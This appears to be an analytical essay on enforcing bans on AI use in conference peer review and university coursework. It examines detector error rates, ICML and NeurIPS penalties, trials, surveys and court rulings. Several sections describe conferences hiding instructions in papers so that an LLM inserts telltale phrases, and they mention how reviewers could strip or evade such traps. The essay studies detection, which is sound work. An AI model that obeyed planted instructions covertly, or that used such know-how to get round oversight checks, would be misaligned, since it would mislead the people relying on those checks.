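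The evidence is much weaker for authors who had AI polish their papers, which the rule allowed. Nobody had polished the FAccT papers with ChatGPT, so those papers can't show how often a detector wrongly flags polished writing. The ten altered passages are relevant, but they are a very small sample. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of polished passages would still get all ten right about 6% of the time.

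Testing whole papers offsets some of this. If Pangram wrongly flags 3% of polished windows, as it did with polished reviews, a 6,000-word paper with 60 windows would have about two false flags, while the lowest threshold for rejection would be 30. But an author's style might cause the same error in many windows, and the short reviews that Saha and colleagues tested provide no evidence on whether it does.

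The same doubt affects the 79 papers in the second row. If Pangram misreads an author's style, it will probably misread all of that author's papers, so a second high score adds less evidence than it seems to. An author could also lose a paper because of a co-author's other submission. Someone who submits several long arguments alone may well have had a machine write them, so the organisers had reason to be suspicious. But that seems a good reason to ask for a process record. These authors had no ordinary right to show one, while 123 others with scores of 80% to 90% did.

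The lower threshold for the 22 papers in the third row also applies to authors who truthfully declared no AI use. They are probably safe, because no FAccT paper reached 50%. An author who polished a paper with AI and forgot to declare it is at greater risk.

### Who should have to prove what?

The 123 authors had until 15 June to send a link to an online copy of their paper with its version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's largest edits, and the final text. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that a human had checked its work. The organisers said they might accept equivalent evidence if the authors argued well for it.

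NeurIPS gives two main reasons for putting this burden on authors. Someone who uses AI heavily but responsibly often produces a paper that looks the same as a violator's, and only the author knows whether it broke the rule. AI-written text also leaves the checking to reviewers, who are volunteers and already have too much to read. The organisers thought it wrong to burden the whole research community with making finer distinctions, and they didn't think declarations were enough because so many papers were apparently breaking the rule.

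These are good reasons for asking authors to keep records, but the organisers asked for them late. The rule they reprinted required a declaration and an attestation but did not mention version histories. An author who wrote on a laptop and saved over each draft could have fully complied and still had no version history to send. Authors who used no AI would also have had no "before" and "after" versions to identify, and could only have hoped that the organisers would accept something else.

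If authors know about the requirement before they start, they can reduce their risk of wrongful punishment by keeping their drafts, so obeying the rule helps protect them. NeurIPS expects such records to become the default in future years.

By the reasoning in Feess and colleagues' model, organisers can fairly desk-reject a paper on weaker evidence than they would need for a ban of several years or a finding of misconduct. A desk rejection delays the author by months and causes some embarrassment, but they can submit the paper elsewhere.

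NeurIPS published its account before the deadline for the 123 authors, so it gives no results for them. Authors who cleared themselves would show that a score of 80% to 90% can be wrong. But even a full count would be hard to interpret, because those who failed to clear themselves or withdrew would include both violators and people who hadn't kept their drafts.

### Do near-zero error rates solve the problem?

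Institutions that use the best detectors can argue that a false-positive rate of 1% is out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno tested the version of Pangram that NeurIPS used and found one false flag among 5,000 human abstracts, which implies a true rate between 0.0005% and 0.11%. The next table applies different false-positive rates to the opening example, in which 2% of the 10,000 pieces are in violation and the detector correctly flags 120 of them.

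| Compliant work | False-positive rate | Wrong flags | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted abstracts | 0.02% | 2 | 98% |
| Unassisted abstracts, if the true rate is at the top of the range | 0.11% | 11 | 92% |
| The opening example | 1% | 98 | 55% |
| Reviews polished by AI, where the rule allows it | 3.1% | 304 | 28% |

The reply is largely right for unassisted prose of a reasonable length. A flag is still good evidence even when few people cheat, and most of the remaining errors are missed violations. Pangram labelled 45.2% of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences as fully human, compared with 26.5% in the social sciences. People who break the same rule in different fields may therefore face quite different risks of being caught.

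A high predictive value doesn't help the people who are wrongly flagged, and a large conference may have dozens of them. Saha and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 0.1% would produce 75 wrongful accusations among the 75,000 reviews at NeurIPS 2025. That may be acceptable if the penalty is a request to explain, but the conference needs a second, independent source of evidence before it imposes a long ban.

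The near-zero rates may also depend on which of a detector's labels an institution counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both rarely labelled an essay "AI". But GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when "Mixed" labels and less confident verdicts were also counted, and Pangram's was much higher when "Mixed" labels were counted. The effect may vary with the kind of text, since Pangram never applied the "Mixed" label to the purely human reviews that Saha and colleagues tested. A university with a total ban has a reason to count "Mixed" labels, since any AI use breaks its rule, but doing so could remove much of the protection that the low rates seem to offer.

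The reply fails for AI-polished work. The last row of the table shows the worst case, in which everyone who complies has AI polish their writing. If only a third do, and the test flags none of the others, the 120 correct flags come with about 101 wrong ones, slightly more than in the opening example. Short passages are also riskier than the table suggests, because detectors are less accurate on them.

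A match from the hidden-instruction test is much stronger evidence than any of these flags. A committee that wants a severe penalty could therefore limit it to these matches and use a text detector's flag only as a reason to ask for drafts.

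## What happened when conferences banned AI in peer review?

The best-documented attempt to enforce an AI ban with a heavy penalty took place at ICML 2026. The conference rejected 497 papers because reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs used them anyway. The organisers also ran a randomised trial of the ban and surveyed reviewers afterwards, so there are several separate measures of how many people obeyed.

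### How ICML's ban worked

ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026 it offered a choice between a total ban and a more permissive policy, which allowed LLMs for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, and Kim and colleagues report that they did so for 29.4% of the 23,918 main-track papers. Of the 16,824 reviewers who stated a preference, 16.2% preferred the ban, 33.9% preferred the permissive policy and 49.9% would accept either.

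According to Agarwal and colleagues, the organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive policy. Some reviewers still had less choice than this suggests. Area chairs, who each oversee the reviews for a group of papers, recruited 486 extra reviewers late in the process, and all of them had to follow the ban. Authors who demanded the ban for their own paper also had to be willing to follow it when they reviewed other people's. This seems fair, but some reviewers may have accepted the ban mainly to protect their own work.

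About 63% of reviewers, or roughly 11,300 people, worked under the ban. They saw a reminder of it on every paper they were assigned. ICML had warned them that violations "may result in actions by the program chairs", including the rejection of their own submissions. Many had submissions at stake, because ICML requires some authors, called reciprocal reviewers, to review in return for having their papers considered.

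### The reviewers ICML caught

ICML looked for violations with the hidden-instruction test and didn't use text detectors. The test caught 506 reviewers under the ban, about 4.5% of the total, and flagged 795 of their reviews, or 1.5% of the roughly 53,000 that reviewers wrote under the ban. ICML deleted the flagged reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, belonging to 398 reciprocal reviewers. The other 108 people were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration, so they lost none. (An early version of the announcement by Agarwal and colleagues wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and some accounts may still repeat this.)

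Fifty-one reviewers had more than half of their reviews flagged. ICML removed them from the conference's reviewer pool and deleted everything they had written.

Most of the people ICML caught probably didn't paste in an LLM's answer for every paper. Reviewers under the ban wrote nearly five reviews each on average, but those caught had only 1.6 flagged on average. If someone pasted LLM answers into five reviews, and the LLM followed the hidden instruction 80% of the time, the test would flag at least three of the five about 94% of the time. Only 10% of those caught had more than half of their reviews flagged. The rest must have written some reviews themselves or used an LLM in ways that the test misses.

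The evidence against these reviewers was strong. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the chance of even one false flag among all the reviews under the ban at one in 10,000, and some of the reviewers wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility. But the penalty also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Most machine learning papers have several authors, and ICML rejected their paper if one of them broke the ban when reviewing. This gives co-authors a reason to remind each other of the rules, though they can hardly watch each other write reviews. The penalty also wasted the time of other reviewers, because some of the rejected papers already had a full set of reviews.

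ICML accepted 26.6% of submissions in 2026, so if the 497 papers were typical, nearly three-quarters of them would have been rejected anyway. A rejection might still be a serious setback for a doctoral student who needs one more publication to graduate.

### Did the ban change what reviewers did?

ICML randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. The trial included only reviewers who would accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed the permissive one. Kim and colleagues then ran 500 reviews from each group through Pangram, which labelled 48.2% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those under the permissive policy.

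The ban reduced the share of reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" or "Mixed" by about a fifth, from 64.6% to 51.8%. About half of the reviews under a total ban still showed signs of AI text.

The real rate of violation could well be higher than the measured rate. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labels most AI-polished reviews "Human", and it can't detect a reviewer who asked an LLM to explain the paper and then wrote the review alone. The measured rate could instead be too high, because Pangram might label a review "Mixed" if a spelling or grammar checker had heavily rewritten it, and ICML exempted inadvertent use of LLMs inside such tools.

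A broader sample, which included reviewers with a firm preference, shows how much depended on who was reviewing.

| Reviewer's preference | Policy they had to follow | Reviews labelled human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 59.0% |
| Either | Ban | 47.4% |
| Either | Permissive | 37.0% |
| Permissive | Permissive | 29.0% |

People who had asked for the ban were the most likely to obey it, but 41% of their reviews still contained apparent AI text.

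The trial varied the rule but not the penalty, so it can't show how much severity matters. Both groups had read the same warning about losing their papers, and no group faced a ban with a mild penalty or none. The 13-point difference could come from fear of desk rejection, willingness to follow a rule, or both. To separate these causes, a conference would have to ban LLMs for everyone and randomly vary the penalty it announced.

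ICML announced the rejections in March 2026, after it had collected the reviews, so reviewers were responding to a warning that nobody had yet seen carried out. The 497 rejections might make the warning a stronger deterrent in later years.

ICML also ran the hidden-instruction test on about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, without punishing anyone. It flagged 2.9% of them, about twice the rate under the ban. This comparison is weaker than the trial because it includes everyone who had chosen the permissive policy, which let reviewers upload papers to an LLM for some purposes. If the ban caused the difference, it cut the pasting of LLM output from an uploaded paper by about half but reduced AI text in general by only a fifth. A penalty aimed at what the test can detect might well produce that pattern, but so would concealment, since reviewers under the ban had the most reason to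 work around the test.

### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026, after the conference had made its decisions, 1,311 reviewers answered an anonymous survey. Of the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% admitted using an LLM.

The survey figure of 22.5% is hard to reconcile with the Pangram result, because 22.5% of reviewers can't have written about half of the reviews unless they reviewed far more papers than everyone else. The survey figure is probably too low. Only about 7% of reviewers responded, and ICML did not invite reviewers it had caught. Among respondents, 41% had won the conference's top award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for these awards raised the figure only to 23.3%, but conscientious people may be more likely to answer a survey whether or not they win awards. Some respondents may also have hidden their LLM use even though the survey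 was anonymous.

The survey also asked reviewers who had not used an LLM why they hadn't. Of the 609 who gave a reason, 61.7% mentioned the policy. Many also gave other reasons, such as distrust of LLMs, and some would have avoided LLMs under any policy. Still, this suggests that a rule can influence many people even when the conference has little chance of catching them. Much of that influence may have come from conscience, but we can't tell from the answers how many reviewers feared punishment, and people may prefer to say that they respect rules.

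Uncertainty about the rules also seems to have discouraged some area chairs from using LLMs. ICML gave them no specific guidance on LLMs, yet 30.5% of those who explained why they hadn't used one cited policy reasons, such as not knowing whether it was allowed.

Reviewers who admitted inappropriate or doubtful use often blamed their workload, a lack of time, or confusion about what was allowed. Several described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load". A penalty doesn't reduce the workload, but it gives overwhelmed reviewers a reason to decline some papers or submit a short review instead of using AI.

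Even under the permissive policy, 36.5% of 425 reviewers admitted at least one use that it explicitly forbade. About 24% had asked an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% had it draft an outline or part of a review, and 15% had it identify strengths or weaknesses. These violations are more serious than using an LLM to correct a few sentences under a total ban, because they involve the judgement that the policy was meant to protect. They are also much harder to detect. ICLR, which required reviewers to declare LLM use instead of banning it, received many complaints about poor reviews that seemed to come from LLMs.

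### How likely was a violator to be caught?

Dividing the share of reviews that ICML flagged (1.5%) by the share that broke the ban gives a rough estimate of the chance that a violating review was caught. That chance was about 3% if Pangram's estimate that 51.8% of reviews involved AI is correct, or about 7% if the survey's figure of 22.5% is correct.

The second calculation compares a share of reviewers (22.5%) with a share of reviews (1.5%), so it works only if everyone who used an LLM used it for all of their reviews. If they used it for half of them, only about 11% of reviews broke the ban, and each of those reviews had about a 13% chance of being caught. The first calculation assumes that reviewers in the trial were typical of everyone under the ban, and that every review labelled "AI" or "Mixed" was a violation.

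A reviewer could lose a paper over a single flagged review, so the chance of being caught at least once matters more for deterrence than the chance per review.

| Source | Reviewers who broke the ban | Reviewers caught | Chance that a violator was caught at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, if violators used AI for every review | 51.8% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Survey, after adding back the reviewers ICML had excluded | 26% | 4.5% | 17% |

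The 9% would be lower if more people had used AI for only some of their reviews. At the extreme, if every reviewer under the ban had used it for about half of their reviews, the chance would be 4.5%.

These figures allow a rough test of whether the penalty was large enough. About 79% of those caught lost a paper, so a violator's chance of losing one was between 7% and 14%. If an LLM saved a reviewer one day on each of five papers, the rejection would have to be as bad as losing about 37 days at the higher chance, or 73 at the lower one, to outweigh the time saved. It might be that bad for a student with one important paper but not for a professor with ten submissions. The calculation leaves out embarrassment and assumes, incorrectly, that reviewers knew the odds.

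The chance of being caught also varied widely around the average. Reviewers who pasted an LLM's answer unchanged already had a high chance of being caught (perhaps 80% per review), and a desk rejection would have been more than enough to deter them if they had known about it. For those who rewrote the answer, even a lifetime ban would have added little to the expected penalty.

### Did the ban improve the reviews?

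In another part of the trial, ICML took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and randomly moved 1,686 of them to the ban. The results were nearly the same.

| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewers' confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of reviews | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |
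| Quality as rated by area chairs (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. The longer reviews may not have been better, because they mention an earlier experiment in which people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to different policies, the quality ratings did not differ.

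The trial could have missed an effect of AI on reviewers' scores, because the ban changed only some of the reviews. In Kim and colleagues' sample, Pangram labelled as human-written 58.8% of the reviews of papers moved to the ban and 37.0% of the reviews of other papers, a difference of about 22 in every 100. If AI had made each of those 22 reviews a fifth of a point more generous, the average score would have risen by only 0.04 points, too little for the trial to distinguish reliably from chance.

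The trial makes a large average effect unlikely. Rao and colleagues cite a study of ICLR 2024 in which at least 15.8% of reviews were AI-assisted, and those reviews often gave higher scores. This may be partly because generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI. The trial avoids that problem because it assigned the policies at random. But AI could still harm individual authors without changing the average much, by making some reviews too kind and others too harsh.

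Some reasons for a ban don't depend on scores. *The Journal of Clinical Investigation* still forbids reviewers to use AI tools, mainly because authors submit their work in confidence. Its editorial, *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI*, mentions two recent disputes in which researchers suspected that AI companies had benefited from their work, though the companies deny it.

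### A ban at cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) banned reviewers from using generative AI in late 2023. Evanko and Di Natale ran a text detector on 29,544 sets of reviewers' comments that ten AACR journals received between 2021 and 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). They found almost no AI text before ChatGPT and a steep rise from early 2023.

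After the ban, the number of flagged reviews reportedly fell by more than half in the last quarter of 2023. But the reported counts, 46 before and 34 after, show a drop of only 26%, so one of these figures must be wrong. If the counts are right, the drop could easily be due to chance. The rise resumed in 2024, when the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 sets of comments, an average of 87 per quarter and more than twice the number just after the ban.

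The ban's effect may have faded, as the effect of Britain's 1967 drink-driving law did. But LLM use was also growing quickly in 2024, and without similar journals that had no ban to compare with, nobody can tell how many reviews would have been flagged if these journals hadn't had one. Evanko and Di Natale mention no penalty for reviewers who broke the ban, so the journals' experience may be better evidence about weakly enforced bans than about bans with severe penalties.

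The share of flagged reviews was 4.8% in 2024, compared with about half at ICML two years later. The figures are not directly comparable, because machine learning researchers probably use LLMs more than cancer researchers do, and because Kim and colleagues counted every review that Pangram labelled "Mixed".

AACR let authors, unlike reviewers, use AI if they disclosed it. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a report in *Nature* that fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their use of AI. The detector found AI text in 23% of abstracts submitted in 2024, nearly five times the share for reviews. It could not tell whether AI had written a text or only translated or edited it, and authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely to use AI as other authors. Many of the flagged abstracts may therefore involve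 help with English, which authors might not have thought they needed to disclose.

Manuscripts with AI text were much more likely to be rejected before peer review than those without it. This may be because people who write weaker papers use AI more, rather than because editors punished AI use. Either way, an author who hears about the association has a reason not to disclose AI use.

### NeurIPS and the argument over hidden instructions

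NeurIPS reviewed its 2026 papers after ICML had announced its rejections, and many researchers review for both conferences, so NeurIPS could have shown whether ICML's example deterred anyone. NeurIPS (2026) told reviewers in its handbook not to use any LLM except one that the conference would provide for certain papers. It could also desk-reject "grossly negligent" reviewers' own papers, but only as a last resort, after giving the reviewers a chance to fix their reviews.

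Like ICML, NeurIPS hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), these told an LLM to use phrases such as "This work addresses the central challenge". The organisers would not discuss the details because they thought doing so would make the test less effective, and they did not say how many reviewers they had caught. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether violations had become less common since ICML's rejections.

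Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. If the phrases were the same too, the NeurIPS test was weaker than ICML's. A reviewer who found the phrases in one paper could remove them from every review. A phrase as ordinary as the one quoted might also appear in a human review, and the calculation ICML used to guard against false accusations works only if the organisers draw the phrases at random for each paper.

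Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected to the test itself, writing that "a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship" that peer review depends on. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's test and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviews that colleagues had copied from an LLM. Shah has an interest in the method's success, and neither he nor Auer gives data on how reviewers in general feel. In the ICML survey, some respondents praised the test but thought it was "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer LLMs could get around it.

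Authors trust reviewers to read their papers, and the reviewers ICML caught had broken an explicit promise. But testing reviewers secretly means treating them all as possible cheats, and honest volunteers may resent that enough to stop reviewing.

The test can also harm authors. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which made the instruction visible. He assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate reviewers, which NeurIPS forbids, and at first rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading about them online. NeurIPS told reviewers who asked about the instructions not to penalise the authors, but other reviewers may have rejected a paper without asking.

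Telling all reviewers in advance that the files contain a test would prevent this mistake and make the test less of a trap. It would also help some cheaters avoid detection, but perhaps not many, since ICML's test caught 506 reviewers even though it was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

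## Can universities and schools enforce bans in coursework and marking?

Universities can impose heavier penalties than a conference can, up to expulsion, but they prove very few cases compared with the number of students who use AI. *New HEPI and Kortext Report*, by Stephenson and Armstrong, describes a survey of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, of whom 95% used AI in some form and 94% used generative AI to help with assessed work. HEPI is a higher education think tank, and Kortext, a learning technology company, sponsored the survey. Many courses let students ask a chatbot to explain a theory or suggest reading, so the 94% is not a rate of cheating.

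Turnitin reported some AI use in 53.6% of the Australian submissions it checked between October 2025 and April 2026, according to *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* (Jha, 2026). It also reported that 10% "of these submissions" were more than 80% AI-written, which could mean 10% of all submissions or 10% of those with some AI use (about 5% of the total). Course rules probably allowed some of this use.

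### How many students are caught?

The Guardian's *Revealed* draws on records requested from 155 UK universities, 131 of which supplied at least some data. The universities proved almost 7,000 cases of AI cheating in 2023–24, or 5.1 for every 1,000 students, up from 1.6 the year before. Early figures pointed to about 7.5 per 1,000 in 2024–25.

If 10% of students broke an AI rule in 2024–25, the average violator had about a 7.5% chance of having a case proven against them that year. If half of students did, the chance was 1.5%. Both calculations assume that every proven case was a real violation. The true share of violators is unknown, but 59% of the AI-using students in the Melbourne and KPMG survey admitted having ever used AI against the rules.

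The penalties can be severe. Imperial College London's *Academic misconduct cases involving the use of AI* lists 14 cases in 2024–25, and the university found 12 of them proven.

| Penalty at Imperial, 2024–25 | Students |
|---|---|
| Informal reprimand | 1 |
| Zero for the assessment, with a resubmission capped at the pass mark | 2 |
| Zero for the module, with a resubmission for credit only | 5 |
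| Zero for the whole year, with all retakes capped at the pass mark | 3 |
| Expulsion | 1 |

A third of these students lost at least a year's marks. But Imperial has more than 20,000 students, so 12 cases is very few, even if departments dealt with some minor ones themselves. With a 1.5% chance of punishment, a penalty as bad as losing a year amounts to an expected loss of five and a half days. A student who uses an LLM for every essay could easily save more time than that in a year.

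Students may also have switched from plagiarism, which universities detect well, to AI use, which they don't. The Guardian found that proven cases of ordinary plagiarism had fallen from 19 per 1,000 students to 15.2 in 2023–24, and expected them to fall to about 8.5 in 2024–25. On that projection, plagiarism and AI cases together would have dropped from 20.3 per 1,000 to 16 in a single year. It seems more likely that many students replaced copying with an LLM, which produces text that matches no source, than that students became more honest.

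### Do markers notice?

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to unsupervised online exams at the University of Reading, using 33 invented students on five psychology modules. The markers, who did not know about the test, missed 94% of the AI submissions and gave them marks that were on average about half a degree class higher than those of real students.

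Markers do better with a detector, though not as well as the detector alone. In *Detection of GPT-4 Generated Content in Higher Education* (2023), Perkins, Roe and colleagues used prompts designed to evade detection to generate 22 assignments, then mixed them with real students' work. Turnitin identified some AI text in 91% of the generated assignments, but the 15 staff who marked them reported only 54.5% for misconduct. Staff therefore did not report at least eight of the 20 that Turnitin flagged. They may have been unsure what to do because Turnitin identified only about 55% of the text as AI.

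Both experiments used an LLM that is now old, and detectors have improved since then. But a better detector doesn't help if the marker decides not to report the result.

Many cases that do go forward end in a confession. Ziyanak and Abrams's *Communication Strategies in AI Related Plagiarism Cases* describes 149 cases of AI plagiarism between April 2023 and October 2025, in which instructors used Turnitin's detector to identify suspicious work. Only one student denied the accusation. This fits the low false-positive rates researchers have found for the best detectors, but an innocent student who expects a mild penalty may also find it easier to confess than to argue. A threat of expulsion would give guilty students a strong reason not to confess, and the university would then need better evidence.

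### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University (ACU) relied heavily on a detector and then dropped it. Bergin (2025), in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, reports that internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC showed nearly 6,000 alleged misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. ACU's deputy vice-chancellor, Tania Broadley, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said that the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI.

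These figures are hard to reconcile. If ACU received 6,000 referrals, dismissed 1,500 and confirmed the rest, half of the 4,500 confirmed breaches, or 2,250, would not have involved AI. But if 90% of referrals were about AI, only 600 were about anything else. Either the leaked figures are wrong, or many students whom staff referred for using AI were found to have done something different, or many cases ended in neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach. The share of AI accusations that were false is therefore unknown. ACU would not give it to the ABC, and a dismissal doesn't prove that the student was innocent.

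Broadley also said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents obtained by the ABC indicate that staff regularly relied on the detector's report alone. One paramedic student, whose essay the detector had rated 84% AI-written, asked for more evidence and received a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Integrity officers asked students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended.

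The investigations did a lot of harm before anyone reached a verdict. A nursing student named Madeleine waited six months for ACU to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" during that time, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get a graduate job. In a letter to another student, ACU blamed a long wait on the number of referrals and a shortage of staff. If an investigation is itself a punishment, an honest student's risk of punishment is closer to the chance of being accused than to the chance of being found guilty.

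Other accused students seem to suffer too. UWA's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports that 22 of 771 Australian students surveyed said a university had investigated them for some kind of misconduct. Twenty-two is too few for a precise estimate, and guilty students presumably get anxious as well.

In March 2025, ACU announced a pilot in which staff would no longer see the detector's AI scores. By then it had known of problems with the detector for more than a year. It kept the ban on unauthorised AI and told lecturers to refer suspected cases with "appropriate supporting evidence" (ACU, 2025). According to *The problem that no one can outsource to an algorithm*, an article by the consultancy CAQA, the university's concerns included the detector's reliability, the AI text it missed, and students' inability to see how it reached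 its result.

Dropping the detector removed one source of weak accusations, but lecturers can still misjudge a student's prose. In September 2025, one ACU student complained online about being accused of using AI to invent a patient's heart rate.

### What courts and ombudsmen accept

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the student ombudsman for England and Wales, puts the burden of proof on the university. Its *Casework note* tells universities to give students all the evidence, including detector reports, and to weigh a detector's result against other information. The university then decides on the balance of probability, which means it needs to find only that guilt is more likely than not. It should also explain why it didn't choose a lighter penalty.

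In July 2025 the ombudsman published summaries of several complaints, including these five from OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025).

| Evidence against the student | University's penalty | Ombudsman's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Detector report and comparison with the student's other essays | Zero, with any reassessment capped at a pass | Upheld the complaint |
| Turnitin flag and poor answers in an oral exam | Zero, with a resubmission | Upheld the complaint |
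| Turnitin flag and unsatisfactory explanations in an oral exam | Retake of the module with uncapped marks | Partly upheld the complaint |
| Turnitin flag and references that did not exist | Failed module, with capped resits | Settled after the university offered to reconsider |
| Student's admission of undeclared AI use | Zero | Rejected the complaint |

The first student, who is autistic, had supplied plans and notes, and the same software had wrongly flagged another of the student's essays. The OIA accepted that the panel had looked beyond the detector report, but upheld the complaint because the panel hadn't properly considered the student's evidence and had relied on material the student had not seen. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct. In the second case, according to HEPI's *Catching the wrong students* (2026), the university withheld its evidence until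 after the oral exam and dismissed the student's use of Grammarly, a writing assistant, without explanation.

A detector score can start a case, and students tend to win when the university does little to test it. HEPI says that UK universities often rely on the score alone. The ombudsman sees only a small share of AI cases, since few students complain and those with light penalties may not bother. Academic discipline of every kind made up 5% of the 4,234 complaints in the ombudsman's annual report for 2025.

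New York's best-known ruling was also based on procedure. In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University who is autistic, submitted an essay that Turnitin rated 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI, and his parents tried two other detectors, which found none. In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the judge annulled the university's finding. The accusing professor had later written an email that undermined the accusation, and the university had ignored the parents' results, denied Newby an adviser, and had the same official decide both the case and the appeal.

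The judge in Orion Newby's lawsuit against Adelphi University decided only that the university had no valid basis for finding that he had used AI, and made no general ruling on detectors. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* wrongly says the court found that Newby did not use AI. The penalty was just a plagiarism workshop, but his parents hired a lawyer when they learned that a second offence could lead to expulsion. A severe penalty for repeat offences can therefore make even a mild first penalty expensive to enforce.

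The Dutch Council of State set a higher standard in three rulings in the summer of 2026. It requires universities to establish AI fraud "beyond reasonable doubt", according to Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court*. All three cases concerned errors in references:

- A student in Groningen said ChatGPT had introduced errors when he asked it to reorganise his bibliography. He had an earlier version without them. The university also pointed to three references that were missing from the bibliography, but the judge found all three sources with a simple online search and cleared him of fraud.
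- A student in Rotterdam had ChatGPT compile her bibliographies. Her course allowed AI only with a declaration of the prompts and how she had used the answers. She submitted no declaration for one assignment and an incomplete one for another, and she lost.
- A student in Maastricht denied using AI and blamed her memory, a poor internet connection and incomplete notes. The judge read the notes, could not find the errors in them, and concluded that fraud was the best explanation.

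The Maastricht case shows that even this standard doesn't require a confession or direct proof. The Groningen student won partly because he had kept a process record, and the court said his mistake called for a lower mark rather than a punishment.

Dubai's Court of Cassation upheld a much heavier penalty on 29 October 2026. A university had dismissed a law student over a master's thesis, and the student argued that detection software was unreliable and that dismissal was excessive. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that an expert had found non-existent court rulings in the thesis. The court held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate this other evidence. The ruling came nearly three years after the university first accused the student.

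References that don't exist are good evidence because anyone can check them, whereas nobody can check a detector's percentage by hand. But a student who has an LLM write an essay and then spends half an hour verifying the citations leaves no such evidence. Punishments that survive an appeal may therefore fall mostly on careless students, just as ICML's test caught reviewers who pasted LLM output without editing it.

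### Keeping the detector or switching it off

Chopra (2026), in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*, reports that American universities are turning away from detectors even though AI has made large-scale cheating easier. The University of New England (UNE) in Australia switched off Turnitin's detector in February 2026, for a different reason from ACU's. UNE now allows unrestricted AI use in tasks meant for learning and tests students' knowledge in controlled conditions, so it says it doesn't need the detector's scores.

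The University of Melbourne has kept using the detector. Its students' union, UMSU, describes a student who expected an interrogation but had a hearing of about five minutes. The panel asked one question, told the student it knew how unreliable the technology was, and dropped the allegation a week later.

Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 UK universities. It found that universities rely increasingly on declarations, oral exams and admissions by students, with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect. Unlike a detector score, an oral exam lets students show they know the work. It can still go wrong if the university holds it months later, which was the student's complaint in the second OIA case.

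### Warnings, honour codes and teaching

Universities could also try to persuade students not to cheat. Many American colleges have an honour code, under which students promise not to cheat and often help enforce the rules. McCabe and Treviño (1993), in *Academic Dishonesty*, surveyed more than 6,000 students at 31 colleges and found that those at colleges with honour codes reported less cheating. Students also cheated less if they thought that others would report them or that the penalties were severe, but cheating was most strongly linked to what they believed about their peers' cheating. These are only correlations, and honest students may prefer colleges with honour codes.

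Randomised experiments are less encouraging about the honour-code promise itself. *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) measured cheating directly among 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 people doing an online task for pay. Cheating was slightly lower with an honour code, but the difference could have been due to chance. A stern warning that stated the consequences cut cheating by about half.

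That result gives some support to severe penalties, because the warning took almost no effort and worked even though nobody had increased detection. But a stern warning may also make people think they are more likely to be caught, and that effect could fade with experience, as it seems to have done among British drivers after 1967.

Teaching students how to avoid plagiarism substantially reduced it in an experiment by Dee and Jacob (*Rational Ignorance in Education*, 2012). At a selective American college, they randomly assigned half of the participating classes to complete an online tutorial before submitting their papers. The reduction was largest among students with lower scores on the SAT, a college admission test, who had plagiarised most. A follow-up survey suggested that the tutorial worked by improving students' knowledge rather than by making them more afraid of being caught.

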